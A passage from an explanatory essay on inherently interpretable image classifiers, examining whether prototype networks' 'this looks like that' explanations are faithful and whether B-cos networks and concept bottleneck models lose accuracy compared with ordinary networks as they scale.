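A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images. The best-known version, ProtoPNet, comes from a 2019 paper that Rudin co-wrote. It computes a vector $z_k$ for each location and compares it with learned prototypes $p_l$:

$$s_l=\max_k\,\log\frac{\|z_k-p_l\|^2+1}{\|z_k-p_l\|^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A final layer adds up the similarities with a weight for each class. During training, the software replaces every prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image. It can then show the user that patch and claim that "this looks like that".

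The sum is exact, but the claim that two patches look alike may be false, because the network compares vectors rather than the pictures a user sees. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that saving images as JPEG files, which changed them little to the human eye, drastically reduced the similarity between matching patches. Networks can also give high similarities to parts that may look unrelated to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, reproduces an example from HIVE in which a tree-shaped prototype network gave such bird parts similarities of 0.960 to 0.993.

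A single picture also leaves the user to guess which property matched, since a patch of red wing could stand for colour, feathers or outline. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several training patches for each prototype so that users can see what they have in common. In its user study, people who saw these explanations answered correctly 62.1% of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet's scored 51.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

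With ten prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, comparing every patch token in ViT-Base with every prototype would add only about 9% to the computation in a forward pass. It is harder for a person to read all 10,000 prototypes. The 2025 review describes choosing the number of prototypes as an open problem, since fewer are easier to understand but more tend to give higher accuracy. This trade-off remains even when the best version of the design is as accurate as an ordinary network.

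Researchers are still developing prototype networks but rarely test them with people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) measured how closely its prototypes resembled the input with two automatic scores designed to match human judgement, because collecting judgements from people was not feasible. Across five datasets, including birds and skin lesions, it improved on the scores of ProtoPFormer, a prototype network for ViTs, by 17% on average. A closer resemblance makes the explanation more plausible. To learn whether the network relies on that resemblance, researchers would have to alter the matching feature and see whether the similarity falls.

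### Whether the gap grows with scale

The evidence for Rudin's position on vision is strongest for B-cos networks, which have come within about a percentage point of ordinary networks' accuracy on several ImageNet architectures. CBMs give the best evidence for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. This is probably because a B-cos network changes how units respond but can still use any pattern in the image, while a CBM without leakage can use only what its concepts describe. If its list lacks a useful concept, it must lose accuracy.

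For B-cos ViTs trained from scratch, the accuracy gap with ordinary ViTs shrank with size, from 10.3 points for ViT-Tiny to 0.7 for ViT-Large. But the ordinary ViT-Large was only half a point better than the ordinary ViT-Base. ImageNet's 1.3 million images may have been too few for the larger network to use its extra capacity. If so, the gap was small at that size partly because the ordinary network had gained little from being larger.

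Better training widened the accuracy gap between B-cos networks and their conventional versions. A B-cos ResNet-50 was 0.2 points behind after the standard 90 epochs and 1.4 points behind when both versions were trained with a more elaborate 600-epoch recipe. With that recipe, the B-cos version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer CNN, was 5.0 points behind. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* points out that ConvNeXt's designers had carefully optimised the recipe for their own networks, and predicts that similar effort would help B-cos ones. That is plausible, but the extra tuning would then be another drawback of using B-cos networks.

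The largest B-cos classifier in these comparisons, ViT-Large, has about 300 million parameters, while DINOv3 has 6.7 billion and was trained on far more data. The comparisons therefore don't show whether making a model of that size interpretable would reduce its accuracy. Studies of existing models found no correlation between capability and readability, but they don't answer this question either, because nobody designed those networks to be readable. A direct test would convert several sizes of one foundation model to B-cos networks, give unconverted copies the same extra training, and compare accuracy on many tasks besides ImageNet.
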